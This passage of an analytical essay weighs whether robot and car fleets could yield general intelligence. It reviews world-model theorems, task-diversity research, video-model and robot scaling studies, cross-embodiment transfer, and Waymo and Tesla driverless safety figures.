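Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers are running out of useful human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitating people cannot produce discoveries beyond existing human knowledge. An agent's own experience, they say, has neither limit, because it keeps growing and can become more demanding as the agent improves. They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world and not only on human judgements.

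Silver and Sutton's argument favours learning by acting. A large robot fleet would be an obvious source of such experience, but the acting does not have to be physical. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that practised mathematics by attempting proofs that a computer could check. Proof checkers and ordinary computers both respond to actions, and a data centre can run many copies of each.

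### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether Brooks was right that an agent can do without a model of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and can refer to a video generator or a learned simulator, among other things. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as a set of estimates P̂ of the probabilities P that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

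The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random.

The agent must also be competent at a wide range of goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in several steps or else find an engineer. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it falls short. Its choices then determine a world model whose error satisfies:

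|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time and that δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 10 subgoals, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.23 of the true probability. With 100 subgoals, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.07.

The proof works out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must push the door ten times and can aim for one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. Its first action shows which result it has chosen. When k is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses it. When k is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The switch at seven out of ten shows that the agent's behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a model of the whole environment, without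 anyone looking inside the agent. A less than perfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the formula allows for error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and agents that see only part of their surroundings, as real robots do. Its result also requires agents to be competent at far fewer goals.

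Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applied. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect competence, at least in an environment this small.

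### Which way the theorem runs

The theorem shows that an agent competent at many goals has learned a world model. Musk's premise is that skill at the fleet's tasks implies general understanding. But the theorem does not show that an agent skilled at one goal, such as driving safely to a destination, must have a model that is useful for anything else.

Richens and colleagues also prove that some skilled agents need no world model. If an agent has to achieve its goals immediately after its first action, it can act optimally even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Driving requires looking further ahead, so this result does not cover it. But a car could handle many moments by reacting well, and the theorem gives no guarantee about an agent whose longer goals are all of one kind.

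A world model is also limited to the environment in which the agent has goals. In the proof, learning how likely the door was to open required goals that involved pushing it. A car with no goals that involve a saucepan could be an excellent driver and have no model of how water boils.

Rare events are another gap. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing some result, with 100 subgoals and a δ of 0.1 the formula allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may not have to learn such events. This matters for driving because its rare cases seem to require the broadest understanding.

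The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent plans with that model. A network trained only to drive might contain a good model of how pedestrians move but be unable to use it to answer a question about crowd safety.

Part of the paper is more encouraging for Musk. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that an accurate world model could in principle support planning for any well-defined goal. They suggest this may explain the unexpected abilities of large AI models. Training on a modest range of tasks could force a model to learn how its environment works, which would then help with tasks it had never practised. A fleet could develop broader abilities from specific skills in the same way, but only within the environment that its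 tasks cover.

### Why the variety of tasks matters

A network can often do well in training by storing a fixed set of skills and picking the right one for each task. This works less well as the number of tasks grows, and at some point a general method may become easier to learn. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports such a point in a simple mathematical setting.

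In each task, a hidden rule multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed weights, summed the results and added random noise. The network received up to 16 examples and had to predict the output for each new input. Its parameters did not change during the test, so it had to work out the rule from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different rules in training, then tested the network on new rules.

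When trained on few rules, the network behaved as if no others could exist, doing very well on those rules and badly on new ones. When trained on many, it came close to the best possible method for any rule of this type, including rules it had never seen. The change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (roughly 16,000 and 33,000).

When the network was above this threshold, more examples of the same rules made it better at new rules, but when it was below, they pushed it further towards the fixed set it already knew. If fleets work similarly, adding millions of cars that all do the same few things could make the shared model more specialised.

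The threshold also rose when each rule had more weights or the network was larger, perhaps because a larger network has more room to store separate solutions. A robot's tasks are much more complicated than these rules, so it could need to learn far more tasks, but 16,000 equations can't be converted into a number of household chores. Even above the threshold, the network learned only to solve new problems of the same mathematical type.

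The mixture of examples matters too. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that in-context learning appeared when the data had many rare categories and when examples of the same thing came in clusters. It was stronger when an item's meaning could change, because the network could not rely on memorising it and had to use the surrounding examples. Language has these properties. For example, an unusual name may appear ten times in one article and then not again for months.

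This finding helps Musk's case, because ordinary driving has some of the same properties. A car may pass dozens of strange temporary signs in one set of roadworks and never see them again. A hand signal can mean "go" from one person and "thank you" from another. Fleet data, though mostly repetitive, might therefore teach a network to adapt quickly to unfamiliar surroundings.

Varied training data also appears to help robots. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built DreamZero, a model that predicts the next few moments of video together with the robot's movements. They trained one version on 500 hours of varied recordings and another on 500 hours of 70 tasks repeated many times. In new places with new objects, the first version averaged 50% progress on simple picking and placing tasks, and the second averaged 33%. Both had the same amount of data,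 so the extra variety probably explains the difference.

### Whether a fleet's work is varied enough

Driving involves an enormous variety of situations but few tasks. Whether a car is passing a school or a flooded field, it has to reach its destination safely using the same few controls. Training a network to drive resembles training it on endless examples of a small number of rules.

A supporter of Musk could answer that predicting video is a varied task. A network that predicts everything in view must deal with dogs, cyclists, building work and police officers, even if the car only steers and brakes. This is a good reason to expect more from a car's world model than from its driving skill. But the cameras see most of these things briefly and from the road, so the network might learn how builders cross a street without learning what they do inside the house.

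Factory work varies even less, because factories divide production into short, repeated jobs. In the experiment with 96 robots, one model spent hours learning to pack a single type of phone box. A company that supplied many kinds of factory could train its shared model on thousands of different jobs, which would be much more useful for developing general understanding than training it on thousands of robots doing the same job.

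Housework is the best candidate for physical work that requires general understanding. The varied recordings for DreamZero came from 22 places, including homes and restaurants, and each contained about 42 subtasks in just over four minutes. Homes contain unfamiliar appliances, awkward combinations of objects, and people who change their minds. Carrying out a request such as "get the spare room ready for my mother" requires some knowledge of what guests need.

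Still, owners would mostly ask for the same things. A million robots each doing 30 chores a day would record 30 million chores daily, but perhaps only a few hundred different kinds. The number of kinds depends on what makes two tasks different. Ye and colleagues count folding socks as a new task for a robot trained on shirts, because it requires different movements. On a stricter view, tidying and cooking are both just handling objects. A fleet of household robots could pass a threshold for learning new chores and remain far from one for learning mathematics. Much of what it needed to know about guests and mothers would probably also come from text.

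### Text as a record of thought

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, disputes the analogy between predicting text and predicting video. Forum user latentnumber (2025) posted excerpts from his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, in which he suggests that language models acquired their abilities by observing the human mind and copying what it does. The alternative he considers is that they discovered the same simple way of learning that people use, in which case the same method should work on any rich data, including video.

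Levine argues that models trained to predict video had not become as capable as language models because text records what people have already learned about the world. In his view, a language model can copy some of their ways of thinking from text without finding out how people learned to think that way. A model can't do the same with video, because a camera records a falling cup without anybody's thoughts about why it fell.

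This objection removes the main reason for optimism about premise 3. Training models to predict text may have taught them to reason because the text already contained reasoning. A fleet's recordings include some results of thought, such as a driver's decision to slow down, but not the reasoning behind them. Levine's argument leaves open whether a better learning method could get more from physical data.

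Language models also show that a system can reason without ever having controlled a body. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* compares GPT to a blind oracle that only hears the prisoners in Plato's cave talk about the shadows on their wall. The paper finds it remarkable how much GPT still learns about the world. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at MIT suggest that language and vision models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. If they are right, models might eventually learn much the same things from text as from video. However, the evidence for convergence has weakened, as tests on larger and more realistic sets of captioned images found that the representations of the two kinds of model match only broadly.

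Text leaves out physical details such as force and timing, so a model trained on text alone may lack skills needed for AGI if AGI is defined to include physical work. Physical data is therefore a useful addition, but this does not show that it can produce general reasoning by itself.

### What video models can do without special training

Video models have since provided some evidence against Levine's view. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video carried out the task. They tried 62 kinds of task informally and measured performance on seven. Veo 3 had not been trained specifically for any of these tasks, but it could trace the outlines of objects, show how a tool would be used and complete symmetrical patterns.

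Given ten attempts at a small maze, Veo 3 solved it at least once 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, released only months earlier. That is impressive for a system built to make videos, though a user would need a way to pick out the correct attempt. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo 3 receives them, and it may have solved some of the puzzles. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for the mazes and a few other tasks by giving the picture to a language model on its own, which could not solve them reliably.

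*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared a video model with a language model of similar size, fine-tuning a small number of added parameters in each. Both models received the same puzzles, as pictures for the video model and as text for the language model. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. After 100 training examples of finding a path between two points, the video model drew a connected path 87% of the time and the language model about 21%.

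By Chollet's standard, which rewards learning from little data, this is evidence that video can teach something general. The language model did better at chess, probably because people have written so much about it. Nearly all the other puzzles involved shapes and positions, so the video model's advantage may not extend beyond spatial problems. Both models were also small, and larger language models available at the time solved more of ARC-AGI than the video model did.

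The best language models have since become much stronger at visual puzzles too. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solve Vision with Code*, used a benchmark of 500 problems that ask for a video showing the solution. They gave three leading AI coding agents the same starting picture and instruction that the video models had received. The agents were not allowed to use a video generator, so they wrote programs that drew the solution frame by frame. Their overall scores ranged from 0.893 to 0.923, and the best video model scored 0.670. This table compares that video model with the highest-scoring agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra:

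| Type of problem | Coding agent | Best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 0.964 | 0.741 |
| Perception | 0.942 | 0.488 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.903 | 0.771 |
| Transformation | 0.908 | 0.840 |
| Knowledge | 0.872 | 0.699 |

The comparison favours the video model in one way, because its developers had trained it on the benchmark's types of problem. *VR-JEPA* (2026) notes that half of the benchmark's 100 tasks belong to families in its training set. Seedance 2.0, a commercial video model without that training, scored only 0.499. However, Luo and colleagues think the agents' lead in perception is exaggerated, because code can measure positions and colours exactly. The gap was smallest for transformation, where objects change over time, and they suggest that video may be a more natural way to learn about such changes.

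These puzzles mostly have answers that a program can calculate from the picture. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic scenes to test video models on 27 kinds of task, such as moving objects and untying a knot. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0%, a score that combines progress towards the goal with obeying the rules on the way. The score depends partly on task selection, since the benchmark kept only tasks that at least one model could solve and at least one could not. The models often broke rules or let objects change midway through, and rarely corrected an early mistake.

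He and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on artificial puzzles and found that the improvement carried over to realistic scenes, but only for skills that the puzzles had covered. This fits the results on task variety, since video training still needed the right tasks in the data.

DreamZero shows how these abilities can help a real robot. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on internet video and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from remotely operated robots. They tested it on ten tasks absent from those recordings, including ironing and untying shoelaces. It averaged 39.5% progress, compared with 16.3% for the best rival, a vision-language-action model that had also trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Progress is a generous measure because it includes partial credit, which the rivals often earned by grasping an object regardless of the instruction. In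 a second set of new tasks, on another kind of robot, DreamZero made 49% progress but finished only 22.5% of its attempts.

Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to a different two-armed robot with 30 minutes of new recordings. It then handled pumpkins and teddy bears that were absent from those recordings. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* quotes MIT professor Vincent Sitzmann's more ambitious "decades-out goal" of loading a pretrained AI onto a completely new robot and letting it work out how its own body moves. DreamZero had far less to work out, because its second robot had grippers much like the first one's. In Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues' *RoboJEPA* (2026), a world model trained on robot recordings likewise guided a robot arm towards the result shown in a picture without training for that task, but the tasks were grasping, lifting and moving objects.

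These results give premise 3 more support than it had in 2022, because learning to predict video has produced abilities that nobody trained for. But they give little support to the idea that data from robot fleets would produce such abilities. Ye and colleagues gave the same 500 hours of robot recordings, and no other robot data, to models pretrained on internet images and text instead of video. Those models made less than 1% progress on the new tasks. The models also differed in design and in what they learned to predict, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But every model had the same robot recordings, so the recordings cannot explain it, and much of DreamZero's ability to attempt new tasks probably comes from internet video.

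## What more robot data has produced so far

Musk's fourth premise is that general abilities nobody designed will appear with enough scale. Companies have now trained robot models on up to half a million hours of physical data, which is enough for a first test. If the premise is right, models trained on more data should gain abilities that earlier models lacked, and what they learn in one domain should help them in others. There is some evidence of both, but nearly all of it concerns moving and handling objects.

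### How researchers fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a curve that shows how a model's error falls as its training data, its number of parameters or the computing used to train it grows. The simplest kind is a power law:

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D꜀ and α are constants. With an α of 0.3, doubling the data cuts the error by about a fifth, whether the dataset grows from 1,000 hours to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Each further cut of about a fifth therefore requires twice as much additional data as the last.

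To find the constants, researchers train copies of a model on different amounts of data and measure each copy's error on recordings kept out of training. They choose the values that bring the curve closest to those measurements. A stricter test is to fit the curve to small training runs and check whether it predicts the result of a larger one. Many researchers also add a constant for error that no amount of data would remove, such as error caused by cameras missing information the task requires.

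For robots, the error is usually the gap between the movement a model predicts and the movement in the recording. This gap is an imperfect guide to whether the robot will finish the job. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which the version of a network with the lowest prediction error completed tasks significantly less often than the best-performing version. It is also hard to tell from a smooth curve whether a model has gained new abilities, since its average error can fall steadily either way.

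### Larger datasets and better handling

The largest datasets belong to Generalist, a robotics company. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained versions on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets. The results followed a power law closely enough for Generalist to use it to estimate how much data a customer's task would need.

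More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. The highest rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of data on the task itself. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume.

Its next model, GEN-1, followed in April 2026. By then the dataset had grown to half a million hours, and Generalist said the base model had trained on no robot data at all, only on recordings from devices worn by people. The company then adapted it to each task with about an hour of robot data. This table gives success rates in percent:

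| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The first two columns are the fairer comparison because they differ mainly in pretraining. GEN-1 also had a better training method, reinforcement learning, and new techniques for running the model, so its lead over GEN-0 cannot all come from extra data. Generalist chose the tasks and acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything it has tried.

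Xiaomi ran a cleaner test of the effect of data alone, in which every version of the model started from the same internet-trained vision-language model and went through the same final stage of robot training. The full pretraining set contains over 100,000 hours of data, but Xiaomi used about 20,000 hours for the scaling experiments to save computing. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports how often robots succeeded at four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects that were new to them.

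| Physical data in pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

Across the three versions with physical pretraining, each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by about a fifth. If that continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would take roughly 800 million hours of data. A million robots working ten hours a day could record that in under three months, which is an argument for a very large fleet. But three data points are a weak basis for extrapolating 40,000-fold, and GEN-1 reached 99% success on its simpler tasks with far less data.

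The improvement was in reliability. The final stage of training included all four jobs, so the robots were doing work they had trained on, but in unfamiliar rooms. Doubling the model from 5 to 10 billion parameters raised success from 75% to 79%, a smaller gain than adding data produced.

Success rates can also rise with more data and still be low. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on recordings of nine kinds of two-armed robot under remote control. On 25 tasks, success rose steadily as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and showed no sign of levelling off. They then fine-tuned the model on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks and tested it on those tasks with four kinds of robot. It succeeded in about 17% of attempts, compared with 13% for the best of three rival models. On one kind of robot, it completed one task every time and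 failed many others every time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model in simulation, where it succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. Their real-world tasks came from a public benchmark designed to be varied, and about half of the basic actions in them were not among the 100 most common in the pretraining data. Results on this benchmark are probably a better guide to how well robots handle objects in general than results on three tasks chosen by a company, although the model tested had much less training data than GEN-1.

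Researchers have measured the same kind of improvement in driving. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, who used 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict how traffic will move and plan a path through it. The models' error fell as a power law of the computing used to train them. Performance also improved in tests where the model's own driving affected what happened next, which is better evidence than prediction error alone. To make the best use of extra computing, the model had to grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, which is awkward for carmakers because a car can carry only a small computer.

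The driving study gives Musk good reason to expect better driving from more data and computing. It did not test anything else.

### When more of the same data stops helping

In several studies, the variety of training data mattered more than the amount. In one experiment summarised in *Physical AI*, researchers trained robots on single tasks with recordings from handheld grippers. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, but extra demonstrations in places already covered soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. By this measure, a fleet that visits a million homes would have a great advantage over one that repeats a few jobs in a few factories.

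Very precise work has a different limit. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, ran more than 100 training experiments in simulation. In one task, a robot arm had to push a square peg into a hole. The researchers varied the clearance between peg and hole, then estimated how many demonstrations the robot needed for a given success rate. The results fitted this formula:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

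N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance, and m and n are constants for the task and success rate. The important number is c, the tightest clearance the system can approach however much data it gets. Suppose a robot needs 10 times as many demonstrations at 4 millimetres above this limit as it would for a very loose hole. It would then need 100 times as many at 2 millimetres above the limit, and 10,000 times as many at 1 millimetre.

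The limit depended on the equipment and the kind of demonstration. It was 2.35 millimetres in the basic setup, rose to 3.85 without the camera on the robot's wrist, and fell to 1.27 when the demonstrator inserted the peg differently. The original demonstrator paused at the hole to make small corrections and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. The new demonstrator inserted the peg without pausing and succeeded only about half the time, but the training set included only its successes, which were easier to learn from.

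Xu and colleagues have not yet confirmed the formula on real robots. If it holds there, a company could not make up for a missing sensor by deploying more robots. Tesla's decision to limit the sensing in Optimus's hands could therefore matter more for fine work than the size of its fleet.

### Whether new abilities appeared

All these results could come from robots getting steadily better at tasks they could already do to some extent. The clearest evidence of new abilities comes from RoboJEPA, the world model that earlier guided a robot arm towards the result shown in a picture. Zholus and colleagues trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets. They fitted scaling laws to the versions with up to 2 billion parameters and used these laws to predict the error of the larger ones. The most accurate law was a power law whose slope changed with the amount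 of computing, and its predictions were two to three times closer than those of an ordinary power law.

While the error fell smoothly, the robot's abilities in a simulated kitchen appeared at different points:

| Ability | Computing used in training when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a chosen position | About 10²⁰ operations |
| Doing so while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ operations |
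| Reaching around an obstacle | About 10²¹ operations |
| Pushing an object towards a target | About 10²² operations |

No model below about 10²² operations succeeded at pushing. The scoring may have exaggerated the jump in performance, since each attempt counted only as a success or a failure. But the obstacle task had a graded score, and the small models still levelled off at about 0.3. Their gripper got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle, so the larger models had gained an ability that the smaller ones lacked.

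This supports the idea that scale can produce abilities nobody programmed. However, every version had the same datasets to learn from, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The versions differed in size and training compute, and increasing either doesn't require a fleet. The benefit of scale also depended on the training method. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, extra scale brought no clear benefit on the obstacle task, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The benefit became clear only after Zholus and colleagues switched to ten-step predictions and added sharper images. A company that had scaled up the first method might have concluded that the ability would never emerge.

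On a real robot arm, progress was more gradual. Even very small models sometimes succeeded. The largest grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. Models with at least 2 billion parameters learned to keep the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

Generalist also reported a threshold in model size: its models with about 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept learning. The company called this a phase transition in intelligence, but it could just mean that the smaller models had reached the limit of their capacity. In the precision experiments, a small network trained to roll a ball to a target did not improve reliably with more data, while a larger one did. A company therefore needs a large enough model to benefit from a large fleet, but the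 model's size does not determine what it will learn.

GEN-1 also showed behaviour that its developers had not specifically taught it. If a robot sorting car parts knocked a washer out of position in its grip, it could put the washer down and pick it up again, press it against a slot to shift its hold, or use its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries are far outside the training data. That is hard to judge, because the training data covers half a million hours of people at work and must include many fumbled objects. The recoveries are still useful, because a factory robot that stopped whenever a washer slipped would be much less valuable.

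A later model, GEN-1.5, may be more important for Musk's claim. Generalist says it can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration and credits this to pretraining on large amounts of physical experience. This is in-context learning, which GPT-3 became famous for doing with text. Under Chollet's definition, learning from 12 seconds of demonstration is much better evidence of intelligence than a 99% success rate after long practice.

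The significance of this result depends on how different the new tasks were from those in pretraining. Working out from one demonstration which box to open is much easier than working out how to use an unfamiliar tool. Either way, the ability still concerns handling objects, but this is the kind of result to expect if premise 4 is true, because learning from a demonstration is useful for many kinds of tasks.

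Xiaomi's model can sometimes complete tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded at 80% of single skills, 57% of longer tasks it had trained on and 32% of longer tasks it had not, where the best earlier result was 15%. On another benchmark, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a success rate of under 4% for open-ended instructions, which was still the best of the models tested.

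### What carries over to another body

If general understanding were emerging, skills should carry over from one machine to another, and the best evidence that they do comes from walking. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which researchers generated about 1,000 robot bodies on a computer and trained a model to control them. Adding new bodies improved the model's performance on unfamiliar ones much more than adding data from the same bodies did. Without further training, the best version could control two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

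Experience also carries over between robots that handle objects. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 could work in homes it had never seen, although 97.6% of the examples in its first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots in homes. Those sources included both other kinds of robot and the web, so the figure does not show how much each contributed. In blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute, pretraining on many tasks cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. Without further training on a specific task, the pretrained model's results were mixed.

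The tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit depends on how similar the robots' bodies are. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, one of the rival models, succeeded in 3% to 6% of attempts on three kinds of robot, but in 14% on the fourth, the Galaxea R1Pro. Wu and colleagues think this is because the model's pretraining included a lot of data from the Galaxea. GR00T matched π0.5 on that robot but did worse than it on the other three.

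*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers still have to do before a shared model can control a new body. They have to connect the model's plans to skills the robot already has. They also have to match its commands to the robot's controls, because the same instruction to move the hand slightly forward may make one robot press gently and another press too hard. The robot then has to keep a stable grip while an object slips or bends, and stop safely and recover when something goes wrong.

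Domae and colleagues grouped 21 systems or groups of methods by which of these stages still needed the most work. None fell into the safety and recovery category. The researchers take this as a sign that the field has hardly begun to study recovery as part of these models, not that the problem is solved.

A fleet of identical robots avoids much of this work. Tesla's plan has this advantage, since an improvement learned by one Optimus should suit every other one of the same design. But if Tesla redesigned the hand, its older recordings would lose some of their value. A general intelligence should also cope with an unfamiliar body more easily than today's models do. People can learn to use crutches or an excavator without months of new training data.

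### From people, simulators and cars to robots

In the EgoMimic study, summarised in *Physical AI*, adding an hour of human data improved a model trained on both human and robot data more than adding an hour of robot data. The researchers designed the robot to resemble a person and recorded both with the same sensors. A person could give about 1,400 demonstrations in an hour, compared with 135 by remote control, which helps explain the result.

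Simulation can also replace a good deal of the data from real robots. The researchers who built the InternData-A1 dataset pretrained a model with the same design as π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, entirely on 630,000 simulated recordings. It performed as well in simulation and on real tasks as the official version, which had been trained largely on data from real robots. *Physical AI* adds that simulated data works best where success depends mainly on shapes and positions. Simulators are worse at predicting friction and the behavior of soft materials, so data from real robots is harder to replace for jobs such as kneading dough.

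These comparisons support the idea that physical skill transfers between sources, but they weaken the case for a fleet. GEN-1's base model learned from people, the π0 experiment used a simulator, and both did well with little or no pretraining on real robots.

For Tesla, the most important transfer would be from cars to humanoids. The handling studies described here included no driving data, and the Waymo study measured only driving, so none of them tests Pathak's objection that Tesla's driving data will not help Optimus to generalise. The survey by Domae and colleagues suggests that different machines can share perception more easily than control, so training on Tesla's driving data might help a robot find stairs without helping it carry a tray up them.

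### Which way general ability travels

Most developers of robot models start with a network trained on internet data. Xiaomi did, as did Wu and colleagues, and both used a version of Qwen, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ideally, researchers would measure how much of a robot's breadth comes from the internet training by training two versions on the same robot data, one with the internet-trained network and one without. None of the scaling studies above made that comparison, though some of their experiments come close.

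Xiaomi's experiment did the reverse, keeping the internet-trained network but removing the physical pretraining, which cut success from 75% to 26%. Without physical pretraining, the robot failed every time at putting away shoes. This supports Musk's case by showing that physical data adds something important. But even without physical pretraining, the model could do some of the work after the final stage of robot training.

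Zholus and colleagues instead changed the separate network, already trained on video, that RoboJEPA uses to turn camera images into useful features. With the latest version of that network, RoboJEPA improved predictably as it grew, but with the previous version it did not. The earlier training therefore helped determine whether further training on robot data was useful.

GEN-1 could be the most important exception, because Generalist says it trained the model from scratch on its own physical data. If that means it used no internet-trained network at all, GEN-1 shows that a model can become excellent at physical work without abilities learned from web data. It would also be the best model to study for signs of general intelligence emerging from physical experience, but the abilities Generalist has reported are all physical.

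Internet data can also give robots new behaviour directly. In the DreamGen experiment, described in *Physical AI*, researchers adapted a pretrained video model to a humanoid robot, using recordings of it doing one task, picking things up and putting them down, in one place. They then had the model generate videos of the robot doing other things, and worked out which movements would produce each video. After training on these videos and movements, the robot could perform 22 new behaviours, some in new places. One task could not have taught it all of these, so much of the variety must have come from the video model's earlier training.

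*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that got its general ability from a main model with no robot training. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, watched a few demonstrations, broke each task into steps and directed the robot through software tools that handled grasping and movement. It checked the result of each step and saved methods that worked for later use. Its parameters never changed, but it succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a set of standard simulated tasks and 92.4% when the researchers altered the conditions. It could also complete some tasks without demonstrations, although Nie and colleagues found this unreliable. The system still needed other software for precise movement, so it had not acquired physical skill as GEN-1 had.

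There is much less evidence of transfer in the other direction, from robot data to language and reasoning. Developers often take steps to stop robot training from damaging what a model already knows. During pretraining, Xiaomi mixed in one vision-language example for every nine physical ones to preserve the model's original abilities. Astribot, a Chinese robot maker, did something similar with its model Lumo-1. The company's paper *Mind to Hand* (2025) warns that some ways of training a vision-language model to control a robot can make the model worse at understanding instructions. If robot data strengthened general reasoning by itself, developers would have less need for these precautions.

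Lumo-1 improved at reasoning about physical scenes, such as planning and spatial understanding. But Astribot had first trained the model on images and text chosen to teach those skills, and the robot recordings it added later came with written reasoning. *Mind to Hand* therefore gives no reason to think that the robots' movements taught Lumo-1 to reason.

None of the robot and driving studies in this section measured whether physical data improved a model at unrelated tasks, such as algebra or summarising a contract. Such a gain would be far better evidence for Musk's claim than a slightly higher success rate at folding boxes. Robotics researchers could have missed it, because they mostly test robots on physical tasks.

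## Where general ability has come from so far

Musk's fifth premise is that fleets supply something decisive that training in data centres does not. Progress since he spoke in 2022 provides a rough test of this. Tesla and Waymo have used data from their cars to build driving systems, while AI companies have trained models in data centres on text and code and improved them by reinforcement learning. So far, the models trained in data centres have learned to do a much wider range of things than the driving systems.

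### Driving without supervision

In 2022 Musk was certain only that cars would become far better drivers than people. Waymo's cars reached that point first. Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it relies on crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

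Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, its robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles with no safety staff on board, in six cities in Texas and Florida. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla reported no injuries caused by its robotaxis and estimated that human drivers would have caused about nine collisions with injuries. That is encouraging, but Tesla counted only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. The distance is also too short to judge how often the robotaxis have serious-injury crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 of these per million miles, or 0.65 over 3.1 million, so an average driver would have a roughly even chance of covering that distance without one.

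Tesla's robotaxis also avoid much of what human drivers deal with. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), they operate in zones that cover only parts of each city, mainly take slow routes, and mostly stay off highways. Customers' own cars may be able to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only in those zones and as part of Tesla's taxi network.

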